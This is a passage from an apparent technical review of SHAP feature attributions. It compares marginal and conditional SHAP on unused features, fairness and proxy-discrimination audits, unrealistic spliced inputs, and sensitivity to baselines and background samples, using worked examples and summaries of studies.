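### Publishing the limits with the attribution

A more practical reply to the critics is that an attribution can be useful if its provider states what it means. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. Three items describe the question by stating the model and output, what counts as a feature, and the reference. Four describe the method, including the value function, the properties it satisfies and the error from approximation. The last three cover evidence: a check that the attributions change when the model's parameters are randomised, a measure of accuracy or stability, and the known problems that apply.

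In their example, a study of a credit model with 14 features reports that it used marginal Tree SHAP with 1,000 training rows as background, and warns that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. Readers could then see which side of the catch-22 the researchers had chosen, and whether they had counted one fact as two features. But a completed checklist can still mislead. The example reports "no sampling error" because Tree SHAP is exact, although a different sample of 1,000 rows would give somewhat different attributions.

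A checklist helps researchers more than it helps a doctor or a loan applicant. Günther, Szabados and colleagues designed their explanation cards for such readers, in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. One card explains a heart-disease prediction for a 43-year-old patient whose age has an attribution of −0.22. A doctor might draw three conclusions from this number and a plot of other patients' attributions by age:

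- Similar patients have similar attributions for age.
- The model would predict a higher risk if this patient were ten years older, because 53-year-olds have attributions near zero.
- The predicted risk rises steadily with age.

The first holds only if the model is stable around the patient. The other two hold if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, but can fail if features interact. In one example, the attributions for age rose with age among similar patients, while the model's prediction for the patient fell as age increased. The attributions for other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can also change with age, which the plot for age does not show.

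To test these readings, the software takes the 50 most similar patients, varies each one's age while holding the other features fixed, and records how the prediction changes. Dotted lines on the plot mark the largest and smallest changes at each age. The doctor can read the plot as an approximate guide to the effect of age if the lines are close together, but the card includes a warning against doing so if they are far apart.

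This answers much of the criticism from Bilodeau and colleagues, but it does so by adopting their remedy. The dotted lines come from running the model repeatedly, and the doctor could use them without the SHAP values. They also share a weakness with marginal SHAP, because changing age alone can produce unrealistic patients.

Günther and colleagues suggest that the cards could help companies meet the European Union AI Act's transparency rules for high-risk systems, but they have not yet tested whether doctors or applicants who see a card make fewer mistakes. The first of those rules apply from December 2027.

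## Should a feature the model never reads receive credit?

A bank can record on an explanation card which version of SHAP it used, but it still has to choose one. In the loan example, the model never reads savings, yet conditional SHAP gives savings a credit of 0.8, while marginal SHAP gives a credit of 0.

Marginal SHAP has the dummy property for every model, because changing an input that the model ignores cannot change any of the outputs being averaged. With conditional SHAP, the property is guaranteed only if the unused feature is independent of the features the model uses. People who want to know what the program does tend to see the 0.8 as a mistake, but it is part of the answer for those who want to know what they can learn about the score from savings.

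### Why both versions satisfy Shapley's axioms

Shapley's axioms require zero attribution only for a feature that never changes the value function v. Savings change the conditional v, so an attribution of 0.8 is consistent with the axioms.

Sundararajan and Najmi accept this but object that the axioms then have no natural interpretation, since users want properties of the model f. In one of their examples, a model outputs y² and ignores x. Almost every row of data has x = 1, with y equal to 1 or 2 equally often, and one very rare row has x = 5 and y = 5. The output for the rare row is 25, while the average is about 2.5. Either value alone identifies that row, so conditional SHAP gives x and y 11.25 each.

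They use the same rows to argue that conditional SHAP also violates linearity. A second model outputs x, and for the sum of the two models y gets 13.25. They compare this with 22.5 for the first model and 0 for the second, but those figures come from explaining each model with only the feature it uses. If both features are included for both models, y gets 11.25 from the first and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25. Linearity therefore holds for a fixed list of features. Adding an unused feature to the list changes y's attribution, which is the dummy problem again.

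### Unused features in the diabetes data

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in their diabetes data, where a linear model predicted how far the disease had progressed a year later. They trained the model with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and the resulting model used only body mass index (BMI), blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional SHAP gave nonzero attributions to the seven features the model didn't use, while Baseline Shapley gave them all zero.

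Some of that credit may come from the way they matched patients, which can itself spread credit to unused features.

A simulation in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* avoids this problem by estimating how the features vary together. The model is f = 2x₁ + x₃, and an unused feature, x₂, has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. Importance here means a feature's average share of the variance in the model's predictions:

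| | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, used | 2.72 | 4 |
| x₂, unused | 1.28 | 0 |
| x₃, used | 1 | 1 |

In 60 runs with 500 rows each, the 95% confidence interval for x₂'s conditional importance excluded zero every time. The interval for its marginal importance excluded zero in 5% of runs, which is the expected rate of false alarms. The credit that a correlated, unused feature receives therefore comes from the conditional definition, not just from estimation error. The size of that credit is harder to estimate, since the conditional intervals for x₂ contained the true value in only 70% of runs.

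Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a feature to be irrelevant. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) separate several meanings that often get confused. Savings are irrelevant to the loan score in two senses, because changing them never changes the score and they add no information about it once income is known. But they are relevant in a third sense, because on their own they help predict the score. Conditional SHAP gives savings 0.8, the average of the 1.6 they add before income is known and the 0 they add afterwards, so this value does not correspond to any one of these meanings.

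Raskutti and colleagues also describe MinShap, which measures a feature's importance across a population by its smallest contribution instead of its average one. Savings would then get zero credit even with conditional expectations. The drawback is that two identical columns would both get zero, however important they were, because each adds nothing once the other is known.

### Three studies by Chen and colleagues

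In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues argue that the dummy property is desirable for some purposes but not others. They support this with three studies, all using models that are linear or linear in the log-odds.

The first used US health survey data on 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not BMI. Marginal SHAP gave BMI zero credit. When Chen and colleagues explained the model using only its four features, conditional and marginal SHAP gave similar results. When they added BMI, conditional SHAP gave it credit and the other features became relatively less important, although the model had not changed.

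This study has no measure of success, so readers can take its result as support for whichever view they already hold. BMI's credit is misleading about the model's formula but informative about which measurements go with a high predicted risk. Chen and colleagues suggest that such credit could reveal a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive feature that its developers left out. They also note that simpler methods, such as correlation analysis, can find stand-ins for such a feature.

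In the second study, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default on LendingClub loans and ranked each applicant's features by their attributions. They then replaced up to ten feature values with their averages, in ranked order, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The marginal ranking produced much larger falls than the conditional one.

No method could have beaten marginal SHAP on this test, because the model's log-odds are a linear function of the features. Setting feature i to its mean lowers the log-odds by exactly βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is the feature's marginal attribution, so resetting features in order of marginal attribution gives the largest possible fall at every step. Conditional SHAP can rank an unused feature highly, and resetting that feature leaves the log-odds unchanged.

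The test also falls short of the advice a real applicant needs. The features included age, which nobody can set to the average, and the test changed each feature without changing related ones. It measured the model's prediction, not the applicant's ability to repay. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) makes a similar distinction for job applicants, who may be able to change a prediction by changing the effects of being qualified without becoming better qualified.

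For the third study, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They trained a Lasso model and ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions. At every position in the list, the conditional ranking had included more of the 40 genes than the marginal one, and both did better than a random order.

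This measure favours conditional SHAP because it rewards finding causal genes that the model missed. Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and marginal SHAP gives every dropped gene zero. Marginal SHAP can therefore score worse even if it describes the Lasso model perfectly. Conditional SHAP can credit a causal gene that the model dropped, but it also credits correlated genes that have no effect. It was therefore not guaranteed to score better here, whereas marginal SHAP was guaranteed to do so in the LendingClub test.

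Chen and colleagues then replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, which tends to spread weight across correlated features. Marginal SHAP recovered more of the true genes from Elastic Net than from Lasso, and did about as well as conditional SHAP had with Lasso. Training the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. For this task, a scientist may be better off changing the model than the version of SHAP.

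### Fairness audits

Choosing between the versions is hardest when the unused feature is legally protected, such as sex or race. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then compared it with a second model that made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The second model's marginal attribution for sex was zero when averaged over the data, but the conditional attributions were similar for both models.

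Frye and colleagues conclude that the two models have the same gender bias, which marginal SHAP fails to show. This would follow if the models agreed about everyone, since each person would then get the same result from either model. But they disagree about 1.5% of people, which leaves some doubt because those could be the borderline cases in which sex had made the difference. Comparing each model's predictions for men and women would test the conclusion more directly.

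US law distinguishes disparate treatment, the intentional and direct use of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which starts from unequal outcomes, however they arose. A marginal SHAP value of zero for a protected characteristic is some evidence that the model doesn't use it directly, but it is little help in judging whether outcomes are unequal.

Conditional SHAP creates the opposite risk. Sundararajan and Najmi imagine a rule that forbids a model from using a certain feature. If the model complies but the feature is correlated with others, conditional SHAP may still give it a large attribution, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model breaks the rule.

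A zero attribution for a protected attribute does not show that a model is fair, whether the attribution is marginal or conditional. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) treats a negligible SHAP value for a protected attribute as equivalent to demographic parity, meaning that predictions are statistically independent of the attribute. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. A model's output is x₁, which is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The protected feature is x₁², so it is 4 for half the people and 1 for the rest. Its marginal attribution is zero because the model doesn't use it, and its conditional attribution is zero because the average output is 0 in both groups. The predictions still depend on the protected feature, since they are −2 or 2 in one group and −1 or 1 in the other.

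But the scores are more spread out in one group than in the other. If a bank lent to everyone with a score above 1.5, it would accept half of one group and nobody from the other. If the auditor explained the lending decision instead of the score, conditional SHAP would detect this disparity by giving an accepted applicant's protected feature a credit of 0.125.

Mougan and colleagues instead propose training a classifier to guess each person's protected group from the other features' attributions. They treat success as a sign of unequal treatment. In their counterexample, x₁'s attribution is 2 or −2 in one group and 1 or −1 in the other, so a flexible classifier would always guess correctly.

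### Use of a proxy or mere correlation

A model that never reads race can still discriminate through a proxy, such as a zip code. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines proxy use by two conditions: something inside the model must be strongly associated with the protected class, and it must affect the output. Its example is a bank that makes home loans in four areas, two mostly white and two mostly black.

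A simplified version shows what each kind of SHAP can detect. Suppose the areas are equally large and completely segregated, and half the people in each are very interested in a loan. The applicant is white, very interested and receives an offer. The base value is 0.5 under every rule below, so the attributions add up to 0.5:

| The bank offers loans to | Marginal: race | Marginal: zip code | Conditional: race | Conditional: zip code |
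|---|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants, using race | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| People in the two white areas | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| People in one white and one black area | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Interested people in white areas and uninterested people in black areas | 0 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Marginal SHAP shows whether the bank reads race directly, but not whether it uses zip codes to select white applicants or in a way unrelated to race. Conditional SHAP makes that distinction, but gives the same result whether the bank reads race or infers it, so an auditor would learn more by calculating both.

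In the last row, the bank makes offers to black and white applicants at the same rate, but the black applicants who get offers are the ones least likely to accept. Comparing offer rates would not reveal this. Conditional SHAP gives race a small attribution because race predicts the decision once the applicant's interest is known.

Real cases are less clear because a feature can be related to race and also be relevant to the decision. If average income differs between racial groups, conditional SHAP will usually give race some credit in a model that uses only income. Datta and colleagues would not call income a proxy in that case, because their strict definition requires a proxy and the protected class to predict each other, and people of the same race have widely varying incomes. They also leave people to judge whether a particular use of a proxy is acceptable, since a business need may justify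 it.

Auditors have no agreed definition of proxy discrimination to apply. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, observes that almost everyone condemns it while disagreeing about what it is. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) describes a legal view on which a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome because of its link with the protected characteristic, but not if it merely happens to be correlated with that characteristic. Conditional SHAP cannot distinguish these cases, because it depends on how the features vary together and not on why. Causal definitions, such as the one in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), account for the reason but require a causal graph.

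Conditional credit for a protected feature is therefore a reason to investigate a model. It shows that the feature carries information about the model's output, but it doesn't establish that the model uses a proxy.

An audit of one model may also not apply to the next one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers two strongly correlated features of similar importance, only one of which is a proxy for a protected characteristic. According to its theorem, a SHAP audit of a single trained model will flag the proxy about half the time, depending on the random seed used in training. The paper recommends training many models and combining their attributions. This makes sense for evaluating a training method, but a bank rejects an applicant using one particular model. If that model relied on zip code, averaging its attributions with those of models the bank never used could hide that.

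### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues answer the dispute by choosing marginal SHAP for explanations that should be "true to the model" and conditional SHAP for those that should be "true to the data". Sarpong and Commey take a similar view of attribution methods in general. They think asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

A programmer checking whether a loan model reads a forbidden field needs the dummy property, but a biologist choosing genes for further tests may be better off without it. The LendingClub and leukaemia studies are weaker support than they appear, because each compared the methods on a purpose that one of them was already suited to.

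"True to the data" also overstates what conditional SHAP does, since it still explains the model's predictions, including the wrong ones, and gives credit to features that have no effect on the outcome. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) makes this objection to a related Shapley measure of predictive importance, stating that a feature gets zero only if it is independent of the outcome and of every other feature. This condition is slightly too strict, since a feature correlated only with other uninformative features also gets zero, but few features in real datasets meet even the weaker condition.

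Fairness audits are the main difficulty for the proposal, because an auditor needs to know both what the model reads and how its decisions relate to protected groups. The sensible choice for an audit is to report both versions and a direct comparison of outcomes.

Chen and colleagues suggest avoiding the choice by rebuilding the model's inputs so that they are independent, which would make both versions agree. In the loan example, the bank could keep income and replace savings with the part of savings that income does not predict. Income would then get 2 and the remainder 0. But the bank could equally keep savings and replace income with the part that savings do not predict, in which case savings would get 1.6 and the remainder 0.4. The bank would still have to decide which feature should get the credit for what they share.

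The choice may matter little to people who use the explanations at work. In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, reviewers judged 3,735 cases, some with an explanation and some without, and none of the Shapley variants reliably improved the accuracy of their decisions. Conditional explanations made reviewers more confident than no explanation did (odds ratio 1.58), while the effect of marginal explanations was small enough to be chance (1.11). This is a reason for caution about conditional SHAP in this setting, since it raised confidence without reliably improving accuracy.

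The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers used fast approximations that picked the same top feature as a slower, more exact calculation 80% of the time for marginal SHAP but only 63% for conditional SHAP. It is also unclear which version a fraud reviewer should use under Chen and colleagues' rule, since the reviewer has to both understand the model's score and judge whether the transaction is fraudulent.

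## Do unrealistic inputs distort the attributions?

Marginal SHAP is meant to be true to the model, but it splices together feature values from different applicants, which can produce off-distribution inputs, such as a high income with very low savings. The training data contained few or no such cases, so training did little to determine the model's output for them. Critics of marginal SHAP think these outputs should not affect the explanation of a real applicant's score.

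### Models that agree on every real case

Take two binary features that always have the same value, 0 or 1 equally often, and a family of models

f = x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂)

where c can be any number. In real data x₁ − x₂ is always zero, so all these models output x₁ and no test on real data can tell them apart. With c = 0, this is the example that Janzing and colleagues used to defend marginal SHAP. For the explained input (1, 1), marginal SHAP runs the model on these inputs:

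| Known features | Inputs to the model | Outputs | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 + c and 1 | 1 + c/2 |
| x₂ | (0, 1) and (1, 1) | −c and 1 | 0.5 − c/2 |
| both | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Averaging over the two orders gives x₁ an attribution of 0.5 + c/2 and x₂ an attribution of −c/2. Only the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) depend on c, and those inputs never occur. Conditional SHAP doesn't use them, so it gives each feature 0.25 whatever c is.

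| c | Model | Marginal: x₁ | Marginal: x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₁ | 0.5 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −1 | x₂ | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 11x₁ − 10x₂ | 5.5 | −5 |

Training can still favour some values of c. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, would push c towards −0.5, where the two versions of SHAP agree. In their 2022 review, Chen and colleagues mention such a penalty as one way to handle correlated features in linear models. But the attributions then depend on the penalty, because the data don't determine them. A decision tree might equally use x₁ alone or x₂ alone.

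The problem can arise even when features are not perfectly correlated. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues prove in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (2021) that the conditional attributions of two models differ by no more than the models' predictions do, if both differences are measured as root mean squares over the data. Marginal attributions have no such limit in general. Roughly, they lack it when splicing produces some combinations of feature values far more often than they occur in real data.

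In one of their examples, two features are almost equal because each is a shared standard normal value plus a little noise of its own. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the output of the model 10(x₁ − x₂) has a standard deviation of only 0.14. Its marginal attributions are 10x₁ and −10x₂, which are typically around 10 in size and almost cancel. These attributions are correct for what would happen if x₁ changed by 1 and x₂ stayed the same, but in the data x₁ never moves that far without x₂.

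Miroshnikov and colleagues, who worked at a US lender, point out that this instability could cause trouble when a lender retrains its model. Almost every applicant might get the same score as before but be given different reasons for it.

### Three ways to extend the same curve

Even some defenders of marginal SHAP accept that extrapolation is a problem. Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, uses a model whose slope changes at zero. The first feature, x₁, is standard normal, and the second, x₂, is 1 if x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. A negative x₁ with x₂ = 1 is therefore impossible, but splicing produces it.

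Suppose the output is x₁ below zero and 2x₁ above it. A regression might represent this as x₁ + x₁x₂, which continues each line past zero. A tree that splits on x₂ first would instead extend each line horizontally, and another tree might not use x₂ at all. If all three fit the data perfectly, they give the same output of 4 for x₁ = 2. Rozenfeld's formulas then give these attributions, from a base value of 0.4:

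| Model | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, marginal SHAP | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Tree that splits on x₂ first, marginal SHAP | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Tree without x₂, marginal SHAP | 3.6 | 0 |
| Any of the three, conditional SHAP | 3.0 | 0.6 |

The conditional row follows from the definition of conditional SHAP. Rozenfeld rejects that method and compares each case only with background rows from the same region, which here means rows with the same x₂. The base value then varies between regions, and the analyst uses causal knowledge to decide which feature gets credit for the variation.

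Rozenfeld tested this on about 680,000 French motor insurance policies, with boosted trees that predicted how often drivers would make claims. Young drivers rarely have a very good bonus-malus score, a rating that insurers base on past claims, so ordinary splicing often pairs a young age with an unrealistically good score. He explained 3,150 predictions twice, first with a general background and then with a background of drivers the same age. The attributions for most features barely changed, but those for the bonus-malus score rose for older drivers and fell for younger ones.

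This pattern would also appear in a linear model that extrapolated perfectly, so it is not good evidence that extrapolation had distorted the original attributions. Young drivers have worse scores on average, so a young driver's score looks less bad when compared with other young drivers' scores, and an older driver's score looks worse when compared with other older drivers' scores. Changing the background changed who each driver was compared with, as well as the number of unrealistic inputs.

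### Explaining outliers

Frye and colleagues ran a simulation in which they knew why each outlier was unusual. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features. In a normal case, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, which flags cases that random splits easily separate from the rest, identified the outliers with 100% accuracy at every noise level.

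An explanation of an outlier counted as correct only if its five largest attributions went to the first five features, the anomalous ones. About a quarter of the marginal SHAP explanations failed at the lowest noise level, and two-thirds failed at the highest. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors. In one case, marginal SHAP gave the seventh feature, which was normal, a larger attribution than three of the five anomalous features.

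The errors come from splicing the known features with values from background rows. Suppose the known features are all normal readings of 1. About half of the background rows have a hidden value of 0, so filling in the missing features from these rows produces a mixture of zeros and ones. The forest flags many of these mixtures as outliers, even though the known features are normal.

The forest's response to the unrealistic inputs seems reasonable, because a mixture of zeros and ones really is an outlier in this simulation, although Frye and colleagues describe it as uncontrolled behaviour outside the data. The marginal explanations were still wrong, so using a model that extrapolates well would not necessarily solve the problem.

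The test was strict, since one misplaced feature made the whole explanation count as wrong. It also gave conditional SHAP an advantage, because Frye and colleagues drew the missing features from the true distribution, which analysts of real data have to estimate. Still, the test checked whether the explanations showed why a case was unusual, which is what users of an outlier detector normally want to know, and marginal SHAP's explanations were often wrong.

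Their experiment with handwritten digits is closer to the usual worry about extrapolation. A network recognised the digits with 98% accuracy, but replacing missing pixels with pixels spliced from other digits produced unreadable images. The marginal attributions depended mainly on coalitions in which most pixels were known, because the network could make sensible predictions only in those cases. With conditional SHAP, it needed far fewer known pixels. The conditional explanations also showed the pen strokes more clearly, although that does not necessarily make them more accurate.

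### Negative shares of accuracy

Frye and colleagues also averaged attributions over a dataset, explaining the probability that the model gave to the correct class for each example. These averages add up to the model's accuracy, measured as the average of those probabilities, minus the accuracy it would get from the class balance alone. One can therefore try to read each feature's average as its share of the accuracy.

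In one experiment, a neural network predicted whether abalone were older than the median age with 78% accuracy. Seven of its eight features were closely correlated lengths and weights. Marginal SHAP gave one feature a large negative average attribution, as if it had made the model less accurate, while conditional SHAP gave every feature a positive average.

A smaller example shows how a negative average can arise. Frye and colleagues suggest thinking of the two features as disease severity and treatment intensity, with death as the outcome. Severely ill patients usually get intensive treatment and are more likely to die, but at any given severity, treatment slightly lowers the risk. Marginal SHAP gives treatment a negative average, and they blame this on giving too much weight to rare combinations, such as intensive treatment for a mild illness.

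But the negative number also contains correct information about the model. Most patients who die had intensive treatment, and that treatment raises the model's predicted chance of survival. Treatment therefore pushes the prediction away from the correct answer in many cases, even though it helps the model interpret severity. The combinations involved are also rare but possible, so the decision tree in this example had data on them.

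The abalone result could have a similar cause if the network used one weight to correct for another, but the averages alone are not enough to confirm this. They do show that a marginal average is not a feature's share of the accuracy, so an analyst who dropped every feature with a negative average could make the model worse.

### The case for using unrealistic inputs

Defenders of marginal SHAP can reply that a model's behaviour outside the data is part of the model, and that only this behaviour distinguishes f = x₁ from f = x₂ in the example above. Chen and colleagues accept that marginal SHAP uses less realistic inputs, but note that using them can show whether a model depends on a person's weight or on their body mass index, which helps with debugging.

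A model can also receive unrealistic inputs in practice. A clerk may mistype someone's income, or the bank may start lending in a country where income and savings are less closely related. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) found that even with more than a million samples and only 23 features, models had to extrapolate beyond the training data in a considerable portion of cases.

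This reply justifies testing a model on unusual inputs, but not the particular mixture of inputs that marginal SHAP uses. In the example with two equal features, suppose typing errors make them differ in one record in a hundred. When one feature is known, about half of the inputs marginal SHAP uses are still combinations that occur only through such errors. New cases outside the training data may also be much more plausible than spliced ones, since someone can be slightly richer than every previous applicant without having an impossible combination of features.

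An attribution also doesn't show how the model behaved on the unusual inputs. With c = 10, an auditor would see attributions of 5.5 and −5 but would not know that they came from impossible cases. Reporting that the model outputs 11 for (1, 0) and −10 for (0, 1) would be more informative. For a robustness check, the bank should choose the errors or changes it expects and run the model on those.

*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) takes a similar position. It grants that unrealistic inputs are useful for debugging and robustness checks, but argues that people usually want to know how a model behaves where it is supposed to perform well. Minorics and Blöbaum, who made the original causal argument for marginal SHAP with Janzing, have moved in this direction. In later work with Taufiq, they argued that a model should be characterised mainly by its behaviour on realistic data, although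 they still prefer interventions to conditional averages.

That seems the better view for an applicant who wants to know the reasons for a score, since the score is the same for every value of c. But the marginal answer is still right for a programmer who wants to know which fields the code reads. Explanations that use unrealistic inputs can also be manipulated, as Kumar and colleagues warn, so an auditor should not rely on them alone.

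ManifoldShap and density weighting reduce the influence of unrealistic inputs, while conditional SHAP avoids them only to the extent that its estimate of the distribution is accurate. Miroshnikov and colleagues propose grouping strongly dependent features and treating each group as one player. If the groups are independent, marginal and conditional SHAP give them the same attributions. In the example with two equal features, the pair gets 0.5 for every c, but this doesn't show which of the two features the model uses.

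### Recent experiments with trained models

Frye and colleagues compared networks trained on census data and found that they made nearly the same predictions but had different marginal attributions. More recent studies cover disagreements between models but do not isolate the error that comes from unrealistic inputs.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) argues that if two tree models make the same predictions, their SHAP attributions become perfectly correlated as the data grows. However, the proof assumes that models that agree on the data also agree on all other inputs, which does not follow when features are dependent. One tree could use x₁ and another x₂, and their marginal attributions would be reversed however much data there was. The paper also reports a perfect correlation in an experiment, but only after removing the variation in training that could have led to different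 trees.

*The Attribution Impossibility* concludes, more pessimistically, that switching to conditional SHAP would not make rankings more stable. Its theorem covers two correlated features with equal effects on the outcome. For any model whose conditional attributions rank one of them higher, there is an equally accurate model that ranks the other higher. This limits conditional SHAP but does not contradict the result of Miroshnikov and colleagues, because two equally accurate models can still make different predictions for individual people.

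The paper's experiment is less relevant than it appears. When the two features had slightly different effects, their ranking flipped at a rate of 0.48 with one version of Tree SHAP and 0.34 with the interventional version. The paper treats the interventional result as evidence about conditional SHAP, but that version computes marginal SHAP, and the paper acknowledges that the software does not exactly implement the conditional method.

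A direct test would be to train many models on the same data, keep those whose predictions closely match on new cases, and compare their marginal attributions. User ratings can't replace this test, because reviewers in the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues rated separate-draw explanations clearest, and those rely on the most unrealistic inputs.

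## How far the choice changes attributions in practice

Two SHAP analyses of the same applicant and model can disagree because they define missing features differently, compare the applicant with different populations, or use different random samples from the same population. Only the last of these differences is noise, which a larger sample reduces.

The table below shows how much income's attribution changes in the loan example, where f = 2 × income, for an applicant with an income of 1. The last column gives the share of all applicants for whom that attribution changes sign.

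| What changes | Income's attribution | Sign changes for |
|---|---|---|
| Population: from all applicants to approved ones | from 2 to −1 | 43% |
| Definition: from marginal to conditional, with a correlation of 0.8 | from 2 to 1.2 | 11% |
| Sample: from one random background of 100 applicants to another | by about 0.2 on average | 4% |

Switching populations reverses the sign of the income attribution for everyone whose income lies between the two groups' averages. Resampling reverses it only for people with nearly average incomes, whose attributions are already close to zero.

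### Changing the definition

In a linear model with two standardised features, the marginal and conditional attributions of the first feature differ by the second term of Rozenfeld's formula, (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂). For the loan model, the effect depends on the correlation as follows:

| Correlation | Average change in income's attribution | Its sign changes for | Savings outrank income for |
|---|---|---|---|
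| 0.1 | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 8% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 11% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 45% | 10% | 36% |

The second column is relative to the average absolute value of income's marginal attribution. The last column shows the share of applicants for whom savings get a larger attribution than income in absolute value, which never happens under marginal SHAP. A correlation of 0.1 makes little difference here, but at 0.3 one applicant in ten gets a different top feature.

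How much the attributions change depends as much on the model as on the correlation between features. If the score were income + savings, the average change at a correlation of 0.8 would be 25% instead of 40%, and the same feature would rank first under both definitions for every applicant. Rankings are most likely to change when a model relies on one of two correlated features and gives little or no weight to the other.

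Simulations with more features also show that weak dependence can matter. Olsen and colleagues explained a linear model with eight features and found that marginal sampling was among the least precise ways to estimate conditional attributions, even at a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring features. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* compares correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.9 and shows that a feature's exact conditional importance across a dataset changes with the correlation even when the model's formula stays the same.

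Fewer studies compare definitions on trained models. *φ-Table* (2025) applied six Shapley-based rankings to one kind of neural network and found that their top five features could differ noticeably. But some of the rankings measure a feature's importance for accuracy or variance across a dataset, so the differences do not come only from how each method fills in missing features.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues better isolated the effect of the definition by using the same models, data and type of approximation for all their variants. Conditional SHAP ranked features differently from the two marginal variants, and attributions computed with a baseline of zero agreed poorly with all three.

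### Changing the reference

Changing the background data changes attributions little if the new data come from the same distribution. *RelShap* (2026) argues that this holds for the choice between the training set and the full dataset, and that large distortions come from heavily skewed or manipulated backgrounds.

The choice of a single baseline can make a much larger difference. In *OperatorSHAP*, Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) tested two reasonable baselines on neural operators, networks that learn to solve physical equations. In one test, the input was a map of how easily fluid passes through each part of a porous material, and the network predicted the solution of the flow equations at a chosen point. They divided the map into 1,024 cells and attributed the prediction to the cells twice, once with missing cells set to zero and once with them set to the map's average.

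The attributions from the two baselines had a median correlation of −0.24. In a second test, on a substance spreading through a material that absorbs it, the median correlation was −0.02. An engineer looking for the most important regions would therefore get almost unrelated answers from the two baselines.

The attributions in the first test differ because setting a cell to zero makes it impermeable. The cells around the chosen point then get most of the credit, since they can cut off the flow into it. With the average value as the baseline, fluid can still pass through every cell, so the credit spreads across the whole map. For problems such as heat flow, where the average of the input is already close to zero, the two baselines are almost the same.

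Stiller and colleagues also measured faithfulness, a common benchmark for attributions. They drew 10,000 random coalitions and checked how well the sum of the known cells' attributions predicted v(S), with 1 as a perfect score. For their own method, which trains a network to produce the attributions, the scores were:

| Test | Baseline of zero | Baseline of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Flow through a porous material | 0.950 | 0.985 |
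| Spreading and absorption | 0.994 | 0.915 |

All four scores are high because the benchmark calculates v(S) with the same baseline that the attributions use. The fall in the second row came mainly from that trained network, since Integrated Gradients scored 0.999 and 1.000 on the same test.

Analysts can therefore use this kind of faithfulness score to check whether an algorithm calculates its attributions accurately, but not to choose a baseline. If they chose the variant with the higher score, they would partly be choosing the value function closest to a simple sum. Stiller and colleagues instead recommend choosing on physical grounds, for example by using an average where a value of zero is impossible.

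### Noise from a finite background

Even after choosing the definition and the population, analysts usually compute marginal SHAP from a sample of rows, so the attributions vary with the sample. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this variation on intensive-care records in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*. They trained a small neural network on 31,442 hospital admissions to predict which patients would die, then explained its predictions for another 13,476 admissions. They tested sample sizes from 100 to 1,000 rows and repeated the calculation with 100 random samples of each size.

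Using 1,000 rows instead of 100 reduced the variance of age's attributions, summed over patients, from 153 to 11. For heart rate, it fell from 27 to 5. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of rows, so using ten times as many should cut the typical error to about a third.

Rankings were harder to stabilise. Yuan and colleagues ranked the features by their total attributions across all the explained patients, ignoring signs, and divided each ranking into quarters. They then compared pairs of rankings with two scores, both of which equal 1 for identical rankings:

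| | 100 rows | 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Same features in each quarter | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Same order within each quarter | 0.43 | 0.64 |

The middle of the ranking was the least stable. With 100 rows, the order score was 0.27 in the second quarter, compared with 0.48 in the top quarter and 0.62 in the bottom one. These results come from only one dataset and one model, but they make sense because a little noise is enough to reorder features of similar importance.

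Choosing the rows more carefully can reduce the noise for the same amount of computation. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (2024) selects rows that together represent the data more closely than a random sample does. This often gave the same error with one-third to one-half as many rows.

### Small changes in size, large changes in rank

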